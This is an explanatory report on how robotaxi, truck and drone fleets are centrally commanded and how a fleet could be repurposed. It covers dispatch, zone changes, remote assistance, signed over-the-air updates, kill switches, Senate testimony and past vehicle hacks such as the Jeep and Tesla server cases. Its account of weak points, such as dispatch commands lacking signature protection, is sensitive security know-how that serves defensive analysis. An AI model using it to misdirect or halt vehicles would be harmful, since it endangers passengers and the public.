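# Control of large commercial autonomous fleets and how they could be repurposed

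## What commercial autonomous fleets are and how they are commanded

An autonomous fleet is a large number of self-driving vehicles or drones that one company runs through shared software and servers. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, but driverless trucks and delivery drones work in much the same way. Each vehicle drives or flies itself using its own sensors and computers. Most other decisions are made centrally, including where the vehicle goes, which roads it may use and which software version it runs. The company that runs the fleet day to day is the operator, and the servers that assign trips, hold accounts, collect data and send out software are the back end.

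Nobody could manage thousands of empty cars without such a centre, but it also lets a few people send commands to thousands of machines on public streets. This raises the question of who can give those commands and who else might gain that ability by hacking, using a supplier's connection, buying the company or passing a law. The answer depends on how many vehicles there are, which companies have some control over them, and what each kind of command can do.

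### How large the fleets are

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026, when *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that it planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027, partly with borrowed money. *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story, adds an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. The reported plan comes from unnamed people familiar with it, and the interim target looks ambitious. Waymo already had at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, according to a city-by-city count from Bloomberg cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026). More than 1,200 were in and around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, which together made up roughly two-thirds of the national fleet. Austin had more than 300, and Atlanta and Miami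 had more than 200 each. The newest cities, such as Denver and Tampa, had a few dozen each.

Tesla's fleet is harder to count because a registered car may not be carrying anyone. In mid-November 2026 Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles on the Texas state register, 773 of them two-seat Cybercabs and the rest Model Ys, against 1,321 for Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported that the Cybercabs alone numbered 1,107 by 26 November, but that riders had logged only 518 of them on the road. Waymo's numbers have the same gap. In the September count, only some 500 of its cars were in the four Texan cities where it ran a service, though its fleet was growing between September and November.

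Distance driven is a better measure of what a fleet does. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, while Tesla's best week came to 558,000, according to the companies' own reports, which Lambert (2026) compares in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. But in November Tesla announced an extension to its Berlin factory that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reported. The Cybercab still carries the public only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

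Growth in China has been just as quick. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's stock exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Pony AI (2026) reported 1,975 in its previous quarterly results. A competitor, WeRide, had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高* (2026).

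Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, reports its size mainly in cities and kilometres. It was in 30 cities by October 2026 and covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. That is about 1.6 million miles a week, under half of Waymo's spring average, and some of those miles may have been driven with safety staff aboard. The only fleet count found for this report is for Wuhan, where Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in late 2024. It comes from a machine-written digest attached to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), so it deserves some caution.

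Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora, an American developer, began running them between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Pony.ai says it has put its newest heavy truck into mass production and is preparing regular service in the southern Chinese cities of Jiangmen and Shenzhen. It is also placing driverless light trucks with logistics companies.

Delivery drones have been in service longer than either. Zipline has flown blood and medical supplies to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016. Wing, another Alphabet company, lowers parcels on a line to suburban homes in the United States and Australia, and Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, has flown meals in Shenzhen since 2021. Drone companies tend to publish the number of deliveries they make (Zipline passed one million in 2024) rather than the number of aircraft they operate, so the size of their fleets is hard to compare with that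 of robotaxi fleets.

The robotaxi counts total more than 11,000 vehicles, a tiny fraction of the billion or more cars in the world. But five companies run nearly all of the robotaxis, and each can reach its whole fleet from its own back end.

### Who has a hand on the vehicle

Tesla builds its cars, writes the driving software, runs the app and operates the service. In other fleets, several companies divide those jobs, and each may hold some control over the fleet.

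The vehicle maker supplies the vehicle that carries the sensors. In November, Waymo's cars registered in Texas included 874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 Ojais, vans made by the Chinese company Zeekr. Pony.ai developed its current models with Toyota and two state-owned Chinese carmakers, BAIC and GAC. A maker may keep a digital connection to vehicles it has sold, which is called supplier access. It can also influence how a fleet operates without such a connection. Weeks after Aurora began running trucks without a driver in 2025, their maker, Paccar, asked for a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed.

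The developer of the driving software has the most control over the vehicle because it decides how the vehicle behaves, and it can keep that control after selling the car. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) reports that outside China, Pony.ai's partners, including Uber, buy robotaxis and put them into service, then pay Pony.ai a technology licence fee for as long as each vehicle lasts, in effect renting the driving software.

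A ride-hailing platform takes the booking. Riders in Austin and Atlanta get Waymo's cars through Uber, and riders in Zagreb get Pony.ai's through Uber or an app called Verne. Sometimes the platform is also the operator. Lyft and Baidu hope to open a service in London in 2027, and under their plan Lyft will run the marketplace and daily operations while Baidu provides the cars and technical support, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). The cars would run on Baidu's software.

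A cloud provider may host the fleet's back end, and a mobile network carries its messages to the cars. Neither company has an ordinary way to direct a car's driving, but either can cut the car's connection to the back end.

Legal ownership may give the least control over an autonomous car. Tesla said in October 2026 that private buyers might receive Cybercabs by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that the buyers would not be able to use the cars. A car without a steering wheel can move only when the company that controls its software allows it.

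### The five command channels

The most ordinary way for a centre to command a vehicle is to assign it a trip. Within seconds, the back end can send a car a destination, such as a rider's pick-up point, a charger or a street where demand is likely to rise. Each message goes to one car, but a single dispatching program generates them all, so changing a rule in that program can redirect a whole city's fleet about as fast as the cars finish their current trips. The command sets the car's destination but doesn't change how it drives, so the car still stops for pedestrians on the way.

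Much of this movement is without passengers. According to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, and miles without any ride assigned had risen by half in three months. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet had outgrown its customers and that cars were moving into position for new territory. Waymo's dispatching, rather than any customer, determined where the cars without an assigned ride went.

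Map and zone changes determine where a car may drive. A robotaxi stays within an area its operator has approved, and the operator can close a street, a freeway network or an entire city to all its cars at once. Waymo took its cars off California's freeways in the spring of 2026 and kept them off for more than two months. In Wuhan, many of Apollo Go's cars stalled on the evening of 31 March, and the company stopped taking orders across the city the next day. It reopened about four months later in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

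An operator can close an area in minutes, but opening one takes weeks or months because someone has to test the new roads and a regulator often has to agree. In mid-August, California's utilities commission approved an expansion for Waymo covering 18 counties, which Waymo said it would enter gradually. The technical share of the delay varies by company. Waymo's software, for example, relies on detailed maps of each street much more than Tesla's does.

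Remote assistance usually starts with a request from the vehicle. When its software cannot resolve a situation, such as a lane full of traffic cones, the car stops or slows and sends pictures to a staff member, who answers a question or suggests a path. The car still drives itself, whereas in remote driving a person at a distance steers and brakes directly. Companies differ in how much control they give their staff. Hubbard found that Waymo's remote team helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about 73 times an hour across the state. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Because each case takes up a person's attention and concerns one car, the number of staff on duty limits how many vehicles anyone could influence this way at one time.

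Over-the-air updates give a company its deepest control over a fleet. The company sends new software or settings to its vehicles by radio, and the new software can change anything that software controls. In a robotaxi, that includes the steering, the brakes, what the cameras record and which commands the vehicle will accept. As a safeguard, vehicles generally check updates for a code signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make.

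Updates are slower than the other channels, because a car normally has to be parked to install one and careful companies try a new version on a few cars first, but they eventually reach every vehicle. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to change their driver-assistance software, it sent the fix over the air. Waymo recalled 672 cars in June 2024, after one of them hit a utility pole, and loaded the corrected software at its depots. The two methods differ little in speed for cars that return to a depot regularly. One company's software may also run on more than one kind of vehicle. Pony AI says the training of its driving software carries over between robotaxis and trucks.

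A stop command, which most people would call a kill switch, halts or disables a vehicle remotely. It works in seconds with a good connection. An operator could design it to apply to one car, one district or the whole fleet. Staff may take a car out of service after its passenger gets out or, more drastically, stop a moving car.

A vehicle can also halt without any command. When a sensor fails or the software can't handle the scene, the vehicle puts itself into a safe stop, which regulations call the minimal risk condition. It pulls over if it can, but it may stop in a live lane, which reduces its own risk of crashing but obstructs the street. A fault or event at the centre, or in something the whole fleet depends on, can stop many vehicles together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Waymo's cars in San Francisco went into safe stops during a power cut in December 2025, and an unnamed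 industry source thought the same kind of mechanism was likely in Wuhan, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Drones have the same five channels, but their safe stop differs because they cannot pull over. Depending on the design, a drone may hover, fly home, land on the nearest clear ground or open a parachute.

### One robotaxi through a day

Dividing California's third-quarter totals by the September count of about 2,100 Waymo cars in the state gives an average of about 20 rides and 170 miles per car per day. The count is a minimum, so the true averages are somewhat lower. The following is an invented day for an average car, based on these figures.

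Before dawn, a Waymo car charges at a San Francisco depot and installs the software released that week. Shortly before six, the back end sends it empty to a neighbourhood where commuters will soon want rides, then assigns it one ride after another, with short empty runs in between. When a water main bursts at ten, staff close the block on the map, and every Waymo in the city drives round it. In the afternoon, the car comes up behind a removal van blocking half its lane, waits, and requests help, and a remote worker confirms that it may pass. An average car needs such help a little less than once a day.

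Shortly after eight in the evening, a passenger reports a smell of burning. Staff send the car a stop command, which orders it to pull over and end its service. Another car picks up the passenger, and a truck takes the first car back to the depot. Stop commands are presumably the rarest of the five kinds, and on most days the car would receive none.

### What a car with a human driver shares

Like the vehicles in these fleets, most new cars that people drive themselves have a mobile connection, report to a back end and accept over-the-air updates. Many also have cameras, and some makers can immobilise a stolen car remotely. These cars far outnumber robotaxis. Tesla's December 2023 recall alone covered well over a hundred times as many cars as all the robotaxi fleets combined.

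No control centre assigns trips to such a car, and the person at the wheel can brake or ignore a strange instruction from the navigation screen. That difference is narrowing. The Model Ys in Tesla's Texas fleet are the same model that Tesla sells to the public, and a private one differs from a robotaxi largely in its software and the permission to use it without a driver.

### What it means to repurpose a fleet

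Repurposing a fleet means using it for something other than the transport or delivery service that its customers and regulators agreed to, regardless of who gives the order or whether the order is lawful. A mayor who sent robotaxis to evacuate a flooded district would be repurposing them, and so would an intruder who parked them across a bridge. Nearly all the uses that people propose or fear fall into four types, which require very different amounts of access.

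Halting vehicles requires the least control. A stop command, a refusal to assign trips, or the failure of a service the vehicles need to run can each do it. This has already happened to many cars at once by accident.

A robotaxi fleet could be used to watch people without changing how the vehicles drive. Robotaxis film the street around them all day in order to work, and the operator holds records of who rode where. Someone with access to the back end could search the existing footage and records, or assign trips so that cars pass a chosen place more often. Of the four uses, this is the hardest for an outsider to notice, because the service continues as normal and empty robotaxis on side streets are common.

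The fleets already carry people or goods, so assigning them different trips is enough to make them serve another customer, for example by moving patients, soldiers or supplies. Trip assignment could also be used to take passengers somewhere they did not choose, but only if they cannot stop the car and open the door.

Directly injuring people with the cars requires the most access. Trip assignment cannot make a car hit anyone, because the car keeps avoiding collisions wherever it is sent. Someone would have to alter the driving software or, in a vehicle that allows remote driving, take control that way. Altering the software means getting a false update past the code signature check or having the authority to sign one. A halted car can also lead to harm without this access, by leaving a passenger on an expressway or blocking an ambulance.

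## The operators' view: central control makes fleets safer

Fleet operators regard central control as a safety feature. An operator that finds a fault can correct it in every vehicle it runs, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake makes only one car safer. Operators also argue that central control gives little power that could be misused, because each vehicle makes its own driving decisions and remote staff can only advise it.

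Aurora (2026) made the second argument most firmly, in a letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. The company wrote that its trucks have no function for steering, braking or accelerating remotely, so neither an employee nor an outsider could use one. A truck acts on a suggestion from remote staff only if its own software finds a safe way to do so. Waymo told Markey much the same about its cars, and added that a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over.

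The crash record is the operators' best evidence. Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony* that the company's cars have about a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers covering the same distance on similar roads. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is large. It is good evidence that the software drives well when everyone at the company wants it to, though it provides little evidence about what would happen if someone with authority over the software did not.

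### One correction for every car

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Officials in Texas then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. On 5 December Waymo announced a recall.

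A traditional recall depends on owners taking their cars to a workshop, and some never do. Waymo only had to change its software, and it believed its recent fixes were already sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It therefore declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

The fixes were not enough. Five of the violations in Austin came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the school district that updates were in place, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported another on 12 January 2026, after the recall. Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

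Even so, the episode partly supports the operators' view. Six vehicles in all passed the stopped bus on 12 January, and nobody could send the other drivers a correction. But shared software spreads faults as widely as fixes, and in this case several attempted fixes did not remove the fault.

### How an update reaches a car

Operators publish little about their procedures, but software changes reach vehicles in a similar way across the industry. An engineer writes a change, and at least one colleague reads it, a step called code review, before it joins the shared code. A build server then turns the approved code into an image, the file that a vehicle's computer can run.

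A tampered-with build server could produce an image that doesn't match the code the reviewers saw, and the difference would be hard to notice because people can't easily read an image the way they read code. Some companies guard against this by building the same code on two separate machines and comparing the results. Engineers then test the image in simulation and in test vehicles.

The next step is code signing. A program computes a short fingerprint of the image, which changes completely if even one character of the image changes, and someone with access to the company's secret key signs the fingerprint. Every vehicle holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. Careful companies keep the secret key inside a tamper-resistant device that signs files but never reveals the key.

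The operator then sends the image to a few cars and watches them before releasing it to the rest. Suppose Waymo starts with 40 of its 4,000 cars. If each drives about 1,000 miles a week, they cover about 40,000 miles in the first week. A fault that occurs once every 1,000 miles would show up about 40 times. One that occurs once every 100,000 miles would have a two-in-three chance of not showing up that week, but would occur about 40 times a week once the whole fleet had the software.

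The school-bus fault was probably of the rarer kind. Peña told senators that Waymo's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week (*Tesla and Waymo execs testify before Senate panel*, 2026). A staged release is also mainly a way to catch accidental faults, and it protects much less against a harmful change that someone made on purpose.

The vehicle downloads the image into spare storage, then recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature itself. It also confirms that the image suits its hardware and is no older than the version it already has, because an old release can have a genuine signature and a known weakness. Once parked, the vehicle installs the image and restarts. If the new software fails its self-test, the vehicle returns to the previous image (rollback).

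Operators discover some faults only after the whole fleet has the new version. Because the vehicles reject older version numbers, the operator usually has to reissue the old code under a new number and sign it again. An emergency correction therefore needs a signature, as a routine release does, and somebody has to be available to sign it.

### Dividing the power to sign

If a single key signs every update, a thief who steals it or one dishonest employee could put false software on every vehicle. Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates that American researchers developed with the car industry, divides the job of signing. Its main idea, according to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), is to keep signed information in two separate stores.

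The image repository lists every update available for every computer in every vehicle. Its keys stay on devices with no network connection. The director repository specifies which of those updates each vehicle should install. It has to respond to vehicles automatically at any hour, so its keys stay online, where an intruder could reach them more easily.

A vehicle's main computer accepts an update only if signed metadata from both repositories identifies the same file. Someone who took over the director could therefore choose only among images that the holders of the offline keys had already approved. The chipmaker Renesas explains in *Securing Automotive Over Air Software Updates* that offline keys are harder to steal remotely because using one requires physical access.

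Uptane also allows threshold signatures, where a vehicle accepts a file only if a minimum number of keyholders have signed it. For example, a company might give keys to Ana in safety, Ben in security and Carla in engineering, and set its vehicles to require signatures from any two of them. If Carla is on a flight when an urgent fix is ready, Ana and Ben can sign it. A car checks the signatures against the three public keys it holds, finds valid signatures from two different keys and installs the fix. If a thief later steals Carla's key and signs a fake update, the car finds only one valid signature and rejects the file. Signing twice with Carla's key wouldn't work either, because the car counts each key only once.

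If each of the three keys has an independent chance *p* of falling into the wrong hands in a year, the chance that at least two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single key.

The arrangement also helps in an emergency. If each person is out of reach a tenth of the time, the company would be unable to sign about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it relied on one person and 27 per cent if it needed all three.

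These figures assume that the three people act independently. Suppose Ana and Ben report to the same executive and would obey an order to sign something harmful. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the executive gives such an order, the annual risk is back to at least one in 100. A car can check how many keys were used, but not whether the people who used them decided separately. Adding more keyholders under the same executive would not help if they would all obey too.

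Uptane is also limited by the small computers in a car, some of which can check only the director's signature. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* acknowledges that such a computer has no truly secure way to cancel a compromised key. Uptane's newer guidance lets these computers make further checks if they are powerful enough. The main computer still does the full comparison, so this weakness is mostly useful to an attacker who can already send messages inside the vehicle.

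### Who can approve a release

A valid signature shows who approved a piece of software, but not whether the software is harmless. Between about 2009 and 2015, for example, Volkswagen sold some 11 million diesel cars whose software could recognise an emissions test and cut pollution fully only during the test. Better protection for the signing keys would not have prevented this, because the company's own engineers worked on the software and managers knew about it. Courts later sent several of them to prison.

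Waymo has given the fullest public account of who approves its software. It uses twelve methods to assess safety, and the person in charge of each one checks a release against set criteria. A committee of senior staff combines the results into a recommendation. A Safety Board of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the company's co-chief executives makes the final decision. According to Peña, Waymo issues no software update without this review.

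Taken literally, that rule applies even to an urgent fix in the middle of the night. Waymo may well have a faster process for emergencies, as many software companies do, but Peña did not describe one in the written testimony or say whether a board member can delegate the decision. Peña also did not explain whether the signing system enforces the board's decision. If board approval is only a company rule, the people who operate the signing system might be able to release software without it.

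Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, told the Senate committee that two people must sign any new vehicle software with individual keys. He compared this to the two-man rule, a safeguard best known from nuclear weapons. Tesla North's *Tesla to Senate* (2026) quotes the same statement. Tesla did not say in its testimony or its letter to Markey who the two people are, or whether the chief executive could instruct both of them.

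Less is known about the other two large operators. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey about its remote staff but did not discuss who approves releases. Markey did not write to Baidu, which does not operate in the United States, and Baidu does not appear to have published a comparable account for Apollo Go.

These arrangements should work best against a lone insider. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026), a study funded by the US Department of Transportation, lists a disgruntled employee among the potential attackers of automated vehicles. Tesla's second signature would stop such a person unless a colleague helped or was careless. It would be much less effective against an order from the company's leaders, because the keyholders are presumably employees who could be fired for refusing. A keyholder outside the company would not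 face that pressure.

Operators reply that they have strong reasons not to give such an order. Jeff Farrah, who heads their trade association, told the senators that the technology will not spread unless the public trusts it, and that this gives companies a massive incentive to prevent intrusions. Moravy and Peña both said their companies would accept liability for a crash caused by a software error.

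That is a good argument against recklessness, but a weaker one against an owner who expects to gain from misuse or a government that leaves the company no choice. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified alongside them, said the companies are the drivers, and that the best guide to a vehicle's safety is whether its company is trustworthy.

The published safeguards also concentrate on updates, the slowest of the five command channels. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning after 50 people ordered its cars to the same dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank. It is very unlikely that the company completed twelve safety reviews first. Waymo can evidently suspend service at short notice, as a safe operator needs to, but it has not said publicly who holds that power or whether a second person has to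 agree.

### The Senate hearing of 4 February 2026

Remote staff became a political issue at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing on self-driving cars in February 2026. Members of both parties wanted reassurance about jobs, cybersecurity and privacy, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

Peña confirmed to Markey that some of the people who help Waymo's cars work in the Philippines, but could not say how many. Peña said they give guidance but do not drive, and that the car is always in charge of the driving. Markey objected that overseas staff might send outdated information, might not hold suitable licences and would create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", as SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reported.

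Markey had described a more serious fear in letters to the companies the day before. Hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre, gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" and use them as weapons, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Senator Markey Opens Investigation into Autonomous Vehicle Companies* (2026). Buddy Carter, a House Republican, also raised concerns about remote staff. Another Republican, Senator Bernie Moreno, was more troubled by Waymo's use of Chinese-built vehicles, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

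Waymo and Tesla both told the committee that outsiders could not take over their cars. Peña said that Waymo isolates its safety-critical systems from external connections, so nobody could hack in and drive a car remotely. Moravy said the same of Tesla's driving controls and added that no one had ever taken control of a Tesla. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputes the last claim, citing a hacker who once gained access to the whole fleet.

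Waymo supplied the missing numbers two weeks later. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of some 3,000 cars. In its letter to Markey, the company said that roughly half of its assistants were in the Philippines, where they had to hold a local driving licence and pass drug tests. The rest worked in Arizona and Michigan. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a specialist team in the United States dealt with crashes or could move a stopped car.

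If Waymo's description is accurate, Markey's worst case is unlikely. Perhaps 35 people work in the Philippines at a time, each answering a request from a car. Intruders who took over their workstations could give bad answers to a few dozen cars at once, but they could not choose a car and steer it. Waymo also says it can move the work to another centre if one goes down. Most of this comes from Waymo itself, though TÜV SÜD, a German testing firm, audited the remote assistance programme in 2025 and agreed that the staff were not driving the cars.

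A wrong answer from remote staff can still lead a car to drive unsafely. When a Waymo stopped behind a school bus in Austin on 12 January, it sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

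*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also suggests that a slow connection or the lack of an American licence might have played a part, though the assistant's location makes the licence explanation unlikely.

A more likely weakness is that a car has much less basis for rejecting an answer when it asked for help because it could not interpret what it saw. In other cases, the software can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect and reject one that leads into a cyclist.

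This is why the word "advice" is in dispute. Miller (2026), in *Normalize talking about the human–AV partnership*, objects to the idea that Waymo had admitted something shameful. The company had already published an account of its remote assistance in 2024. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, accepts that the assistants do not steer, but argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo calls the assistant's answer just one additional input, to which Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

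Koopman is right that an assistant can determine what a car does, as the Austin case shows. But each assistant affects only one car at a time, which matters more for control of a whole fleet than what the assistant's work is called.

In a letter to the safety regulator, Senator Markey called remote assistance an important backup that needs oversight. In March 2026, Markey's office announced plans for a bill on where remote staff may work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is acceptable.

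### Companies whose staff can drive

Of the seven companies, only Tesla lets its staff take direct control of a car, and only as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is stationary, and its software limits them to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says that this allows staff to move a stranded car without waiting for someone to reach it. Staff can also lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's systems and change its destination.

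Waymo has a much narrower tool. Its American specialist team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, the company had never used it outside training.

The table combines information from the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way, in milliseconds.

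| Company | Can staff drive a car remotely? | Where they work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) |
| Tesla | Yes, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | United States | Up to 333 |
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
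| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |

All seven refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, although California's data later revealed Waymo's rate in that state.

Delay matters far more when a person is driving the car remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour, or 4 metres at 30, before the remote driver sees what has happened. Tesla's speed limit therefore reduces the danger from a slow connection as well as from a careless or malicious employee.

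Some companies go further and have staff drive cars remotely. Vay, a German company, does this in Las Vegas to deliver empty rental cars to customers, who then take the wheel. Baidu introduced a remote driving service in 2020 so that staff could take over a robotaxi in difficulty. Remote driving gives one employee more power over a car than any assistant at Waymo has, but not over more cars at once.

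The link between a car and its remote driver also needs protection. Zhang and colleagues built a remote driving system and examined how an intruder might insert false data into that link. The commands are small, so encrypting them takes little computing power. Encrypting all of the video could take more and cause delay, so the researchers hid a small encrypted mark in each frame, which lets the system detect tampering.

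The 10 mph limit that Tesla describes appears to be a software setting, and a company that has no remote driving today could add that ability to vehicles whose steering and brakes already respond to a computer. Changing the limit or adding remote driving would be done through a software update, so the limits on what remote staff can do depend on who can approve a release.

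## The security researchers' view: one break-in could reach a whole fleet

Rules about who may approve a software release do little to stop an intruder who bypasses the approval process. Researchers who test the security of connected vehicles see such an intrusion as the main danger because the vehicles in a fleet are so alike. A flaw in one robotaxi's software is present in every robotaxi running the same version, and if an intruder can exploit it over the mobile network, attacking a second car takes almost no extra effort.

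The back end is an even more valuable target than a single car, because someone who breaks into the servers can do whatever the servers can do to all of the cars. Code signing should stop such an intruder from installing false driving software, but it protects only updates, not the trip assignments, zone changes and stop commands that the back end sends all day. A car has no obvious way to detect that a command came from someone who logged in to the dispatching system with a stolen password. An intruder might therefore halt a fleet, or send it somewhere, without changing the driving software.

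There is strong evidence that outsiders can get in. The evidence that they can then move vehicles is much thinner.

### The Jeep recall

Early research on car hacking assumed that the attacker had already been inside the car, which made it easy to dismiss. In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues found that an outsider could also compromise a modern car through mechanics' tools, a CD player, Bluetooth or the car's own mobile connection.

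The industry took more notice four years later, in July 2015, when security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek wirelessly took over a Jeep Cherokee during a test drive. They got in through its touch-screen entertainment system, cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* (2015). They had worked for several months on an unaltered car from a dealer, according to an FBI notice, IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*.

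Two days after a magazine article described the test, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The recall was so large because one supplier, Harman, had made the radios for Jeeps, Ram pickups, Dodge sports cars and several other models. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), the US safety regulator's closing report, explains that to control a vehicle, an intruder had to get into the radio and also work out how the computers behind it operated. The 1.4 million is therefore the number of vehicles with a vulnerable radio, and nobody demonstrated control of more than one at a time.

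Within six days of the article, Fiat Chrysler and its mobile network, Sprint, had blocked the wireless routes into the cars, and owners did not have to do anything. Correcting the software in the cars took far longer. Only 38 per cent of the cars had the remedy by late October 2015, and it took until July 2017 to reach 98.6 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

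The regulator also looked for real attacks and found 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of which came after the article appeared. Most concerned the radio, the navigation or the air conditioning, and investigators confirmed none of them.

### Tesla's servers

In 2016 researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, applied the brakes of a Tesla Model S from 12 miles away. Tesla fixed the flaw within ten days, according to Electrek. In *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance*, Gunter, Li and colleagues (2021) discuss a remote attack on the same model that researchers published in 2017. They write that Tesla repaired the car quickly, but that until it did "there was a fleet-level vulnerability".

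As far as is publicly known, no one has come closer to commanding a whole fleet of cars than Jason Hughes did in March 2017. Hughes, who dealt in parts from salvaged Teslas and reported security flaws for rewards, got into the server Tesla used to communicate with its customers' cars. He could then pose as any car in the fleet, look up its location and send it commands. Tesla had sold roughly 200,000 cars by then.

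To prove the point, Hughes asked Tesla's head of software security, who was in California, for the identification number of a nearby car. From a house in North Carolina, Hughes then moved the car using Summon, a parking feature that moves an empty car forwards or backwards by a few dozen feet. Tesla fixed the main flaw within hours and the others within days, and paid Hughes $50,000.

Most of this comes from Hughes, as reported by one outlet, Electrek, in *The Big Tesla Hack*. Electrek's editor checked part of it at the time by giving Hughes the number of his own Model S, and Hughes replied with the car's exact location. Tesla also paid Hughes several times its normal maximum reward, which suggests that it took the report seriously.

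Hughes could do little with the cars in 2017 because Summon was the only server command that moved one. A robotaxi's back end can send a car across a city, so an intruder with the same kind of access could do far more today. A few months after the break-in, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that a prankster might one day send every self-driving Tesla to Rhode Island.

### False orders

An outsider can also misdirect a fleet by ordering rides, without breaking into any vehicle. On 1 September 2022, someone placed bulk orders through Yandex Taxi, Russia's largest ride-hailing service, that sent several dozen drivers to the same district of Moscow. Traffic on part of a main road stood still for about 40 minutes according to Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022), or more than two hours according to Security Affairs (2022). The hacker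 collective Anonymous said it had done this with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer group. In response, Yandex changed how its software assigns trips.

Those taxis had human drivers, who could have turned round when they saw the queue. Having drivers made little difference, presumably because each one had what looked like an ordinary order.

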